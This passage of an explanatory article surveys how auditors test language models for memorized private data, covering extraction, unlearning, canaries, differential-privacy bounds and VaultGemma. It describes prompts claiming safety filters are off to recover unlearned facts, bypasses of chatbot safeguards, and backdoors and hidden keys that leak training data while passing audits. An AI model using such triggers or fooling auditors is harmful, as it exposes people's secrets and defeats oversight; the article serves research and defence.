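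Repetition affected these results too. As a control, the researchers tested Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, on *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates. They could extract only four short passages, all famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Phi 4 had probably learned these from other websites. To learn how often a secret occurs, an auditor therefore has to search all the training data, because a number that appears once in the company's email may appear many times elsewhere.

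### Copies with small differences

Most extraction audits count only exact copies, because estimating the probability of near-copies by sampling is slow. If a model produces a near-copy of a passage once in 1,000 attempts, an auditor needs about 100,000 samples to estimate that rate reliably.

In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) present a method that needs less computation, based on the beam search that also recovered parts of *The Da Vinci Code*. The search returns continuations with their exact probabilities, and the auditor adds up the probabilities of those close enough to the original. Because the search may miss some near-copies, the sum is a lower bound on the true probability that the model produces one.

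They applied this to OLMo 2 32B, using passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in its training data. A near-copy could differ from the original 50 tokens by up to five insertions, deletions or substitutions.

| Test | Exact copies only | Near-copies included |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, one attempt | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The standard test, greedy decoding with exact matching, found less than a quarter as many extractable passages as the broadest test. Extraction rates stayed close to zero for 5,000 passages from after the model's training cutoff, so the model's ability to predict text it hasn't memorized explains little of the increase.

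A model can't generate some memorized passages exactly, even when it is likely to generate a near-copy. For Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages were extractable only if near-copies counted. The exact text of 1,289 of these had a probability of zero when the software sampled each token from the 40 most probable, but the model had more than an 85% chance of producing a near-copy of some of them. The differences were often trivial, such as an extra space after a dash.

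For private data, how closely an output must match the secret to count as a leak depends on the secret. Five changed tokens hardly matter in a passage from a novel, but one wrong digit turns an identity number into somebody else's. An audit for the payroll number should accept any spacing or punctuation but require all nine digits. No edit-distance threshold works for a medical diagnosis, because a model can reveal it in completely different words.

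### Memorization that later training hides

Developers usually turn a language model into a chatbot by training it further on example conversations. The standard extraction test works poorly on chatbots because they tend to reply to a prompt instead of continuing it. For example, if a user types "my social security number is", the chatbot may warn the user not to share personal information. That warning does not show whether the model has stored the payroll number.

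Nasr and colleagues found that chat training can hide memorized text without removing it. ChatGPT rarely revealed its training data in normal use, but they could still extract a great deal of it with the right prompts. Luo and colleagues also cite research in which attackers bypassed the safeguards of deployed commercial models at scale. An auditor with access to the model from before chat training should therefore test that version too.

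Similar problems arise with unlearning, in which a developer tries to make a finished model forget particular data. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B on invented biographies of 200 authors, then tried four methods of making it forget two of those authors. A standard test compares the model's behavior on plain questions with that of a model never trained on the two authors. The best method scored 0.999 out of 1 on this test.

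The researchers then had another language model write prompts to recover the facts and revise the ones that failed. Some prompts claimed an academic purpose, and others told the model that its safety filters were off. Depending on the unlearning method, between 72.8% and 84.3% of the responses counted as leaks, compared with 87.5% before unlearning. Plain questions in seven other languages produced leaks only about 3% of the time, although they measured those leaks differently. An auditor who had asked only those questions would have concluded that the model had forgotten almost everything.

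Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) concludes that a model can seem to have forgotten information that can still be recovered. The study supports this conclusion, but its percentages are less certain. The recovery prompts covered only 40 questions about two authors, and a language model judged the answers. When a person checked ten of the judgments, three were wrong. In one case, the judge counted an answer as a leak even though the model had made up the professions of an author's parents.

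Some of the correct answers may also have been guesses. In the paper's main example, the model correctly gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of a fictional author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. A model that had never trained on his biography might well give the same answer. Gupta and colleagues compare their leak rates with those of the original model, but that comparison doesn't show how many answers a model could guess from the names alone.

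*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that scored 100% on forgetting because it produced nonsense when asked for postcodes it was supposed to have forgotten. The researchers still recovered 97% of the postcodes by examining the scores the model gave to possible next tokens. An audit limited to the model's normal replies would have missed them.

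Some privacy defenses also stop a particular attack without removing the information it uses. Aerni and colleagues tested five defenses, including HAMP, which replaces an image classifier's confidence values with random ones but keeps the labels in the same order. This disrupts attacks that rely on the loss, but an attacker can still use the top-ranked label. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defense and focused on the most vulnerable records, they found about ten times as much leakage as earlier evaluations had reported. DP-SGD protected these records better than any of the five defenses at similar accuracy, even with so little noise that its formal guarantee was meaningless.

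### Should canaries be extreme or realistic?

Canaries let auditors decide which secrets to test, but they can choose badly. A string of random characters may leak far more than any real record, and an invented email about a meeting may leak far less than the most exposed real record.

Extreme canaries are the natural choice for testing a claim of differential privacy, since any canary that breaks the guarantee disproves the claim. They are also useful when the auditor doesn't know which real records are most at risk. If extreme canaries show no leak, the real records are probably even safer, but there are exceptions. When Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma with small adapters, random tokens leaked less than plausible emails.

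A company that has made no formal promise may care more about the records it holds than about artificial canaries like Panda and colleagues' new tokens. Aerni and colleagues use natural data instead of fully adversarial datasets for a similar reason. They test defenses that come without a guarantee, which developers choose because they consider the worst case unrealistic.

Within natural data, however, they want to measure the risk to the most vulnerable record, so they look for canaries that leak about as much as that record does. For CIFAR-10, they compared three sets of 500 images at an FPR of 0.1%. Random images would give a TPR of about 4%, the same as the whole dataset. The 500 most vulnerable images gave 63%, because only a few were nearly as exposed as the worst one. Images with randomly chosen wrong labels had a TPR close to the most vulnerable image's 99.9%, and testing them took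 64 models instead of 20,000.

Mislabeled images work well as canaries because the model can't learn the wrong labels from a general rule and has to memorize each one. A set of 500 images of boats on land would be less useful, since the model would learn that boats can be on land. But a canary that works for one training method may fail for another. Some methods learn mainly from the images and ignore their labels, so a wrong label has little effect on what the model memorizes. An auditor who used mislabeled images there could miss a serious leak.

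The company with the writing assistant has no equivalent of the 20,000 models to show which of its emails are most exposed. It could plant realistic messages to the payroll office, each with a random nine-digit number, and repeat them as often as real numbers occur in its email. It could also plant random strings and rare combinations of words, some of them many times. It should report the results for each kind separately. If the payroll messages leak, real numbers are probably at risk too. If only the strange text leaks, the model can memorize private text, but the company still has to find out whether the model has memorized any real secrets.

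## Can any test show that a model does not leak?

Better canaries, longer prompts and stronger attacks make a null result more informative but not conclusive, because a developer can build a system that leaks a secret and still passes every test an auditor could feasibly run.

### A model with a hidden key

Suppose a developer draws a random 128-bit key and puts a short program in front of the writing assistant. If a prompt begins with the key, the program replies with the payroll number. Otherwise it passes the prompt to a model that never trained on the payroll email. There are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so an auditor who tries q different keys at random finds the right one with probability

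q / 2¹²⁸

Anyone who has the key gets the number on the first attempt, but someone guessing a trillion keys per second for a century would have only about a 1 in 10¹⁷ chance of finding it. A cleverer search would not help, because the model gives an ordinary reply to a wrong key, with no hint about the right one. Token probabilities, canaries and membership inference would reveal nothing either.

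An auditor who read the program would find the key, but the developer can prevent this by using digital signatures. The developer keeps the key that creates signatures secret, and the program contains only a second key that checks them. Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*, describe a model service that returns its whole training dataset if a prompt contains a valid signature, and otherwise behaves like a model trained with differential privacy. If nobody can forge signatures, an auditor cannot feasibly distinguish this service from one without this backdoor by querying it. Bell, Thudi and colleagues prove the same result for a service that trains models on datasets its customers submit, so even an auditor who used it to train thousands of models would not detect the backdoor.

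The trigger can be trained into the model itself, so it doesn't need a separate program. In *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks*, Luzon, Amit and colleagues (2024) trained models, including a language model, to release training examples only in response to a trigger.

Ordinary memorization is easier to find because the prompt that brings out the secret is usually natural text. "My social security number is" is one of the first prompts an auditor would try, and a slightly different wording may also work. But even natural triggers rarely turn up by chance. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model with a hidden behavior triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 random outputs was related to the trigger, and that text would not have activated the behavior.

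Ordinary training could also create something like a hidden key by accident. If the payroll email began with a random 32-character reference number, the model might produce the digits only after that number. An auditor with the training data could copy the number into the prompt, but an outsider would have no realistic chance of guessing it.

### How many runs would verify a privacy guarantee?

Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, ask how many times an auditor must run a procedure to verify that it is differentially private. The auditor can choose datasets and see the results, but not the code. The test must meet two conditions:

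- If the procedure satisfies the claimed guarantee, the auditor accepts it with probability at least 2/3.
- If the procedure misses the guarantee by more than a margin α, the auditor rejects it with probability at least 2/3.

If the procedure misses the guarantee by less than α, the auditor may give either verdict.

Gilbert and McMillan prove that verifying privacy is at least as hard as breaking it. Suppose a test needs r training runs per dataset, and a training procedure violates the privacy guarantee by more than α on two email archives, one with the payroll message and one without. An attacker who has r models trained on one of these archives, and wants to know which, can train r more on the archive without the message and run the test on the two sets. The test probably accepts if the original models also came from that archive, since there is then no difference to detect, and probably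 rejects if they came from the archive with the message. The attacker therefore learns, with probability at least 2/3, whether the message was in the training data.

A test can therefore be quick only if an attacker could exploit each violation it must detect just as quickly. If a procedure reveals the message in one training run in a million, an attacker needs on the order of a million runs to notice the leak, and so does any test that must detect it.

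For pure differential privacy, in which δ is zero, no finite number of runs can show that a procedure meets the guarantee. Suppose a procedure publishes the payroll email in one run in a trillion if the email is in the archive, and never if it is not. Its ε is infinite. Ten trillion runs would almost certainly expose the leak, but they would almost certainly miss one that occurs once in 10²⁴ runs. For any number of runs, some procedure violates the guarantee too rarely for the test to detect.

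Approximate differential privacy, in which δ is positive, allows such rare failures, so a finite test exists. The test needs at least on the order of 1/α² runs per dataset, where α is now the smallest excess over δ that it must detect. If α is about as large as δ, this becomes 1/δ². For δ = 10⁻⁸, which Gilbert and McMillan consider typical, that is about 10¹⁶ runs. Each run means training a model, so one machine would need about 19 billion years at one minute per run.

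The square comes from sampling error. Suppose a result should occur in half of all runs, and a violation raises its probability by 10⁻⁸. After r runs, the observed share typically differs from the true share by about 0.5/√r, which falls to 10⁻⁸ only when r reaches 2.5 × 10¹⁵. A violation is easier to detect if it produces a result that would otherwise be impossible. If that result has probability 10⁻⁸, then by the rule of three, about 300 million runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which is still far too many runs for a language model.

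The work the test requires also grows almost in proportion to n, the number of possible results. For a language model, n is the number of possible settings of its weights, and a billion 16-bit weights have 2 to the power of 16 billion settings. An auditor can reduce n to two by recording only a yes-or-no answer for each model, such as whether an attack flags the payroll email, but the test then covers only that attack.

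Verification takes fewer samples if the developer states the probability of every result. The auditor checks that this description satisfies the guarantee and matches the observed results, so they don't have to trust it. For approximate differential privacy, Gilbert and McMillan give a test in which the number of samples grows with √n instead of n. Pure differential privacy also becomes verifiable, provided that no result is too rare. But nobody could write down such a description for a language model.

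### What an auditor has to assume

Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues (2022), in *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy*, prove a stronger result about pure differential privacy. Even if the auditor can collect any number of results and decide when to stop, no estimator of ε can guarantee a stated precision and confidence for every procedure, however modest those requirements are. The auditor has to stop eventually, and the result that reveals the leak may be too rare to have appeared by then.

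This is compatible with Keinan and colleagues' point that a many-run audit can approach the true ε. An auditor who sees only the results still can't tell how many runs are enough.

Gorla and colleagues show that an auditor can estimate ε if the results are numbers in a fixed interval and the slope of their probability density never exceeds a known limit. The limit has to be low enough to rule out narrow spikes and regions where results almost never fall. The auditor divides the interval into bins, counts the results in each bin for two different inputs, and estimates ε as the largest logarithm of the ratio between the two counts in a bin. In one experiment with a true ε of 1, the theory required about 1.9 million samples per input to estimate ε to within 0.5 with 80% confidence. In practice, about 1/400 as many were enough.

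Much of the reassurance comes from the assumption. In that experiment, the interval ran from 0 to 1 and the slope was at most 1.58. Any density that meets these conditions must stay between 0.21 and 1.79, so ε can't exceed 2.1, regardless of the samples.

A company could also lie about smoothness. An estimate that contradicts the company's claimed ε shows that the company misstated either ε or the smoothness. If the estimate agrees, the company may be honest, or it may have hidden a leak in a spike that the auditor assumed could not exist. Gorla and colleagues propose checking whether neighboring bins have similar counts, but in their tests the check missed lies when the true slope limit was close to the claimed one.

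Shi and Ma (2025), in *Auditing Differential Privacy in the Black-Box Setting*, prove a similar result for audits that end in a yes-or-no verdict. Without further assumptions, an auditor who rejects sound procedures at most 5% of the time may accept some unsound ones about 95% of the time, even if they fall far short of the claimed guarantee. Results in their setting can be any real number, so n has no upper limit. If the auditor can assume that a higher result is always stronger evidence for the same one of the two datasets, both error rates can be kept low for sufficiently large violations. Gaussian noise of a fixed size satisfies this assumption, but a hidden spike does not.

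### What changes with code, weights or control of training

These theorems concern the worst procedure anyone could construct and an auditor who sees only its results. They do not show that ordinary training produces leaks this hard to find.

An auditor with the weights can also calculate exactly how likely the model is to output the payroll number after a known prompt with a known sampling method. In the hidden-key system, that probability would be about one in a billion for the payroll prompt, but the system would still reveal the number to anyone with the key.

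Access to the code can help, but no method works for all code. *Deciding Differential Privacy for Programs with Finite Inputs and Outputs* (2019) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program in a simple class, whether it is differentially private. The proof constructs programs that are private only if another program runs forever, and no algorithm can always determine that. *The Complexity of Verifying Boolean Programs as Differentially Private* (Bun, Gaboardi and Glinskih, 2023) shows that an algorithm can decide this for programs whose variables are all true or false, but in the worst case the task is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. *The Complexity of Verifying Loop-Free Programs as Differentially Private* (Gaboardi, Nissim and Purser, 2019) shows that the problem remains hard even without loops. These are worst-case results, and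 a mathematician can still prove that a particular well-structured program is private.

A model's weights can reveal some hidden triggers. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, computed a statistic from the weights of two small language models without running them. The statistic identified part of the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary triggers tested. When the attacker trained the model to keep this statistic low, the method failed in both cases, although the trigger still worked every time.

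*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for some simple types of model, a dishonest trainer can hide a trigger so well that no feasible test finds it, even with the complete weights and training data. The trainer uses the prescribed algorithm and data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions. The triggers change a classifier's decision rather than release training data. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends this work to larger classes of model.

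An auditor with the weights can also train the model further, which may bring back secrets that direct questions miss. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, taught models people's email addresses, then trained them on unrelated text until they recalled fewer. They had each model guess addresses, then fine-tuned it on the guesses to which it assigned the highest probability. In one comparison, this raised the share of real addresses recovered from 42% to 63%. The extra weights from this fine-tuning gave no improvement in a matched model that had never seen the addresses, so the gain was not just better guessing. The method was much less effective on random pairings, so it might not recover a payroll number.

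More training can also unintentionally make a secret extractable again. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) found that email addresses a model had stopped reproducing sometimes reappeared later in training, when new data overlapped with them. A null result therefore applies only to the version of the model the auditor tested.

If the auditor can monitor training, the developer can prove that it followed a private training procedure. Bell and colleagues use cryptographic proofs that reveal neither the data nor the model. For a small classifier of handwritten digits, their method took three hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 hours for an earlier one. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) instead uses a protected part of a processor to monitor training on ordinary graphics chips and certify that it followed the procedure.

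### Honest and adversarial developers

The hidden key matters less if the developer wants the audit to find leaks. Carlini and colleagues distinguish the unintended memorization they measure from attacks in which someone deliberately trains a model to leak. An honest developer has no reason to build a hidden key, so an auditor can treat that possibility as remote and focus on leaks that ordinary training causes. The developer can also hand over the training data, plant canaries and provide every version of the model.

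But an honest developer may use someone else's training code. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (2017) describes malicious code that hid training data in a text classifier's weights. Anyone who had the weights and knew the method could recover 70% of the 10,000 training documents, and the classifier was as accurate as one trained without the malicious code.

An adversarial developer can design a system to pass the audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) shows that a company can pass a fairness audit by changing a few answers if it knows which queries come from the auditor. In a privacy audit, the company could block every nine-digit number in replies to the auditor's account and leave other users' replies unfiltered. Auditors can make this harder by hiding their queries among ordinary ones, but this doesn't help against a hidden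 key. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), also about fairness, concludes that companies with large, flexible models can always manipulate such audits with little loss of accuracy. It recommends giving regulators more than query access.

Even a valid cryptographic proof can mislead if it covers too little. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who copies selected records many times before training, then follows the private procedure correctly and proves it. The guarantee covers each copy separately, so it protects these records much less, as with repeated text in VaultGemma's training data.

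To rule out such tricks, the auditor would have to check the data for copies as well as verify the training steps. Goldwasser and colleagues' attack shows that the random numbers need checking too, for example by having the auditor supply them. The company must also be prevented from swapping in a different model after the audit. Luck and colleagues explain that a cryptographic commitment can do this by fixing the model in advance without revealing it. Users can then demand proof that their replies come from the approved model.

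## What does a mathematical privacy guarantee add?

Proving that a developer followed a privacy-preserving training procedure is useful because mathematicians have proved an upper bound on how much that procedure can leak. This bound holds for every attack, whereas a successful attack gives only a lower bound on leakage.

### How noise hides one record

A model learns through many small updates to its weights. In each update, the software takes a batch of training examples and computes a gradient for each one. The gradient is a list of numbers describing how to change the weights to make that example more probable. A surprising example, such as an email with nine random digits, can have a very large gradient and so change the weights a lot.

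DP-SGD limits this effect and then hides it. Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Membership*, describe each update as follows:

1. Choose the batch at random.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example.
3. Clip the gradients, which means shrinking any that is longer than a limit C to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the total.
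5. Update the weights using the noisy total.

After clipping, adding or removing one example can shift the total by at most C, and the noise makes a shift of that size hard to detect. Each update still reveals a little, so the proof adds up the leakage over all of training.

The random choice of batches also protects the data. *VaultGemma* reports 100,000 updates, an average batch of about 518,000 sequences and a σ of about 0.61. A sequence in the batch can therefore shift the total by up to 1.6 standard deviations of the noise, which an attacker could often notice. But if the batches drew evenly on all 13 trillion tokens, a given sequence was in only about four of the updates, and the attacker doesn't know which. For the whole training run, Google calculated an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

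This limit holds even for an attacker who sees every update, so it also holds for someone who has only the finished weights or can only type prompts. Further training on other data can't weaken it.

### The chance of guessing one secret

Suppose that the payroll number is random and appears in exactly one of VaultGemma's training sequences. An attacker may do anything with the model and then names one number. Some of the models that training could produce would lead this attacker to the right number. Applying the definition of differential privacy to that set of models gives

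P(correct guess) ≤ e^ε · P(correct guess if the model had not trained on the sequence) + δ

Without the sequence, nothing in the model depends on the number, so any guess is right with probability 10⁻⁹. For VaultGemma, the limit is therefore

7.39 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.11 × 10⁻⁹ = 7.5 × 10⁻⁹

Training on the email raises the attacker's chance from one in a billion to at most 7.5 in a billion. Sending more prompts can't raise it above that limit, because the limit already allows for everything the attacker could learn from the model.

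An attacker who can check guesses elsewhere has a better chance, but the same multiplier applies. If the attacker can check a million guesses, the chance is 0.1% without the model and at most 0.74% with it. Someone who already knows seven of the nine digits has a 1% chance of guessing the other two in one try, and the model can raise that to at most 7.4%.

The same reasoning limits how likely the model can become to generate the number. After any prompt, at most 51,000 numbers can each have a probability of 1 in 51,000 or more of being generated. The chance that a random number is among them is about 0.005% if the model was not trained on it and at most 0.04% if it was. The weaker payroll leak from the first example would therefore be very unlikely in VaultGemma if the number occurred in only one sequence.

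### What repetition does to the limit

If the number occurs in several sequences, removing all of them takes several steps, and each step can multiply the attacker's chance by e^ε and add δ. For k sequences and a chance p without any of them, Pradhan and colleagues give the standard formula, known as group privacy:

P(correct guess) ≤ e^(kε) · p + (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) · δ

| Sequences containing the number | Multiplier | Highest possible chance of a correct guess |
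|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 7.5 in a billion |
| 2 | 55 | 56 in a billion |
| 5 | 22,000 | 1 in 45,000 |
| 7 | 1.2 million | 0.12% |
| 10 | 485 million | 49% |
| 11 | 3.6 billion | No limit |

A longer secret has a smaller p, so the guarantee can protect it when there are more copies. But at 13 copies the δ term alone exceeds 1, so the formula sets no limit even for a secret with a thousand random digits. VaultGemma reproduced half a cryptographic hash, which is compatible with its guarantee because the code snippet containing the hash was probably in far more than 13 sequences.

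These limits apply to the worst procedure with the stated ε and δ. The model may leak much less, but the published guarantee doesn't prove that it does.

### What the guarantee treats as one record

The privacy unit in VaultGemma is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may not match a single document or person. To train efficiently, Google packed short documents together and split long ones, so a document of 5,000 tokens spans at least five units.

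Google also sampled documents from higher-quality sources more often. A document could enter the training data up to seven times, although for most sources it was fewer than three. Each copy counts as a separate unit, because Google sampled the documents before packing the text into sequences. For a number that occurs in only one document, the limit could therefore be the 0.12% in the table. If other documents repeat the number, the limit is weaker still.

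The choice of unit matters even more for a company's email. An employee whose phone number is in the signature of 500 messages gets no useful protection from a guarantee for each sequence. To cover all 500 messages, the developer would have to treat all of one person's emails as the unit and clip their combined contribution. Even then, the guarantee would not cover a colleague's email that quotes the number.

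A guarantee also covers only the stage of training that used DP-SGD. Developers often take a model that someone else trained without it and fine-tune the model privately on their own data. Sinha and colleagues warn in *VaultGemma* that private fine-tuning does not erase what the model has already memorized, and that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security. If the payroll email was also in the original training data, as the Enron emails were for the Pythia models, private fine-tuning would not protect it.

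### When an attacker knows that the record is there

Most guarantees compare training with a record and training without it. VaultGemma's guarantee compares training with a sequence and training with a blank sequence in its place, which Pradhan and colleagues consider equivalent in meaning to the usual comparison. But an attacker may already know that a clinic trained on a patient's message and want to know whether the test result in it was positive or negative. In that case, both possible datasets contain the message, but with different test results.

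Changing a record can have twice the effect of removing it. If the two versions have gradients of length C in opposite directions, replacing one with the other shifts the total by 2C. In general, an ε for adding or removing a record guarantees only 2ε for replacing it, and δ grows by a factor of 1 + e^ε. VaultGemma's ε of 2 therefore becomes 4. If both test results are equally likely beforehand, an ε of 4 limits the attacker to 98% accuracy, whereas using the published ε of 2 directly would wrongly give a limit of 88%. The limit for the payroll number doesn't need this correction, because it compares the attacker with someone guessing at random.

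Pradhan and colleagues showed that this difference can matter in practice. They fine-tuned the last layer of an image classifier on 500 photographs, training 2,500 models for each audit, half with one version of a record and half with another. When they used artificial gradients in opposite directions, the lower bound on ε exceeded the value calculated for adding or removing a record and came close to the value calculated for replacing it. Real images with altered content or labels could also push the bound above the add-or-remove value, mainly when each record took part in a large share of the updates. In classifiers trained from scratch, only the artificial gradients did so. All the models were small classifiers, so it is unclear how large the effect would be in a language model.

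A developer who wants to protect the contents of records can calculate ε for replacement directly. This usually gives a lower value than doubling.

### Why a proof still needs an audit

The upper bound holds only if the software does what the proof assumes, and an audit can reveal when it does not.

*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr et al., 2022) audited the published code for a variant of DP-SGD that clips inside each layer of the network. Its developers had reported 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits with an ε of 0.21, which beat earlier methods by a factor of 30. The auditors mislabeled one picture of a digit and drew a checkerboard in its corner. They trained 100,000 models with this picture and 100,000 without it, and flagged a model if its loss on the picture was below a threshold chosen beforehand. They flagged 4,922 models from the first group and 174 from the second. This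 showed, with near certainty, that ε was above 2.79, more than 13 times the claimed value.

The cause was that the code averaged the loss over a batch of 4,096 examples, which divided each gradient by 4,096 before the code clipped it to the limit. One example could still shift the result by the full limit, but the code calculated the noise as if the largest possible shift were 4,096 times smaller, so the noise was too small by the same factor. When the auditors corrected the calculation, the additional noise made the classifier much less accurate.

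The auditors estimate that a smaller audit of 1,000 models, which would take about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claimed ε with 99% confidence. They also knew of two earlier programs with very similar mistakes. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* cites a different kind of error in an example program for JAX, a Google software library. The program reused the keys that generate random numbers. This can produce the same noise twice, but the proof requires fresh noise each time.

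The noise was 4,096 times too small, so the true ε was probably far higher than the 2.79 the audit measured. If the noise had been only a few percent too small, the audit would probably have missed the error. Ruling out such small errors requires checking the code and the proof directly.

### What the guarantee costs

VaultGemma is much less capable than Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size that Google trained without differential privacy. The *VaultGemma* paper compares both with GPT-2, a model from 2019.

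| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, school science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a text continues | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Google's researchers conclude that private training currently produces models as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. Some of that gap may come from the older design and training recipe that VaultGemma takes from Gemma 2.

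In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) also compared VaultGemma with the larger Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same mixture of data. They asked the models to write encyclopedia articles, then had another language model split each article into claims and check them against Wikipedia. For articles on scientific topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B and 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 XL reached 39.1%, although it was trained before any of those Wikipedia articles existed.

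This loss is hard to avoid, because DP-SGD treats a fact found in only one sequence the same way as a secret. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, for 15 passes over the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that occurred once in each pass. At an ε of 30, it learned only facts that occurred 60 times in each pass, and at 13 or below it learned none. Yet by the group privacy formula, an ε of 13 sets no limit on memorization of a nine-digit secret once it occurs in two records, so a model can memorize far less than its guarantee allows.

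Private fine-tuning takes less computation than training a whole model privately, but it may also teach the model little. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles, including new ones about AI products. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of the model's claims about these products were correct. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7%, while private fine-tuning gave 33.8% at an ε of 16 and 31.6% at an ε of 8. A company that privately fine-tunes a writing assistant on its emails may get a model that learns their style but not many of the facts in them.

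### Keeping the secret out of the data

A developer can also bound leakage by showing that a secret was never in the training data. If the payroll number is random and the model never trained on it in any form, the chance of guessing it stays at one in a billion. For this one secret, that is a stronger guarantee than differential privacy (DP) gives at any practical ε, and it doesn't require adding noise that makes the model less accurate.

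It is hard to prove that a secret is absent from the training data. An exact search misses near-copies, numbers written as words and digits split between two messages. The developer could delete every string of nine digits, but this would also remove many harmless invoice and order numbers. A diagnosis has no fixed format, so no such rule would find every mention of it. The search must also cover everything the model trained on, and a company that starts from somebody else's model usually can't search the original data.

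Filtering reduces the number of secrets in the training data but doesn't show that none remain. Google removed certain personal information from VaultGemma's data before training, but its researchers say that sensitive information can survive filtering and give this as a reason to use differential privacy. Ramesh and colleagues cite several studies showing that simple anonymization offers too little protection. An auditor could test a filter by reading a random sample of the filtered documents. If none of 1,000 sampled documents contains an identity number, then by the rule of three, up to 0.3% of all the filtered documents could still contain one, or 30,000 in an archive of ten million emails.

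Removal and differential privacy work well together. Deleting duplicates can reduce a secret from seven sequences to one, which lowers the limit for the payroll number from 0.12% to 7.5 in a billion. Differential privacy also covers secrets that the filter missed.

### Guarantees from simulation

Tests can give an upper bound on how much a procedure reveals if the developer adds noise of a known shape and assumes how the data arose, but tests alone can't do this for every procedure. *PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2022) bases a guarantee on this idea. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory. The developer specifies a probability distribution over possible datasets, draws many datasets from it and runs the procedure on each. The more the results vary, the more noise the developer has to add. The guarantee limits the mutual information between the secret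 data and the published result, which is the average amount that the result reveals about the data.

For a procedure that outputs one number, suppose the results vary with a standard deviation of 3 and the developer adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 6. The mutual information is then at most

½ · ln(1 + 3²/6²) ≈ 0.11 nats

A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. If each record has a 50% chance of being in the data, 0.11 nats limits any membership attack to about 73% accuracy, the same limit as an ε of 1. The developer estimates the variation by simulation, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, which more simulations can raise.

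When the results are stable, this method needs little noise. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) used it to protect an image classifier's answers. The system was 87.8% accurate on CIFAR-10, and even after a million queries no membership attack could be right more than 51.08% of the time. The paper gives 72.3% as the best accuracy for a classifier trained from scratch with an ε of 1. But that classifier can be published, while the protected one has to stay behind an interface that adds noise to each answer.

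Two privacy guarantees can set the same limit on membership attacks but protect a rare secret differently. *PACZero* (Ertan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats 0.33 nats as comparable to an ε of 2, because both give about the same limit on membership attacks. Suppose a procedure publishes the secret payroll number in 1% of runs and otherwise publishes nothing. Learning nine random digits conveys 20.7 nats, so the procedure reveals about 0.21 nats on average, which is within the 0.33-nat limit. An ε of 2 with VaultGemma's δ would rule out the procedure, because that guarantee allows at most a 7.5 in a billion chance of revealing the number.

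A further difficulty, as Ertan and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody can specify the assumed distribution for most training sets, because developers collect the data once from an unknown source. They therefore create the randomness themselves. From 1,000 records, they make 128 random subsets, with each record in exactly half of them, and secretly choose one subset for training. In one version of their method, the fine-tuned model reveals nothing about which subset they chose, and it performs within two percentage points of a model fine-tuned by a similar method without privacy. However, the guarantee assumes that the attacker already knows all 1,000 records. It protects the choice of subset but does not limit what the model reveals about the records' contents.

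In *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) demonstrated the consequence with text. They trained 128 adapters for GPT-2, each on a different selection of private articles, and added noise to the output of one secretly chosen adapter. Ordinary training did not make any adapter output the planted canaries, so they forced every adapter whose selection included a canary to produce it. With enough noise, an attacker could no longer tell whether the chosen adapter had trained on the canary. But the system still output the canary about half the time, whether or not the chosen adapter had trained on it. Half of all the adapters had memorized the canary, and the noise made the system choose nearly at random between their answer and that of the other half.

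## What do developers and regulators accept as evidence?

A developer who trains a model without a mathematical guarantee has to rely mainly on tests. Google has published memorization tests for several of its models. European data protection authorities ask for more evidence than such tests can provide when a developer claims that a model is anonymous.

### Google's memorization tests

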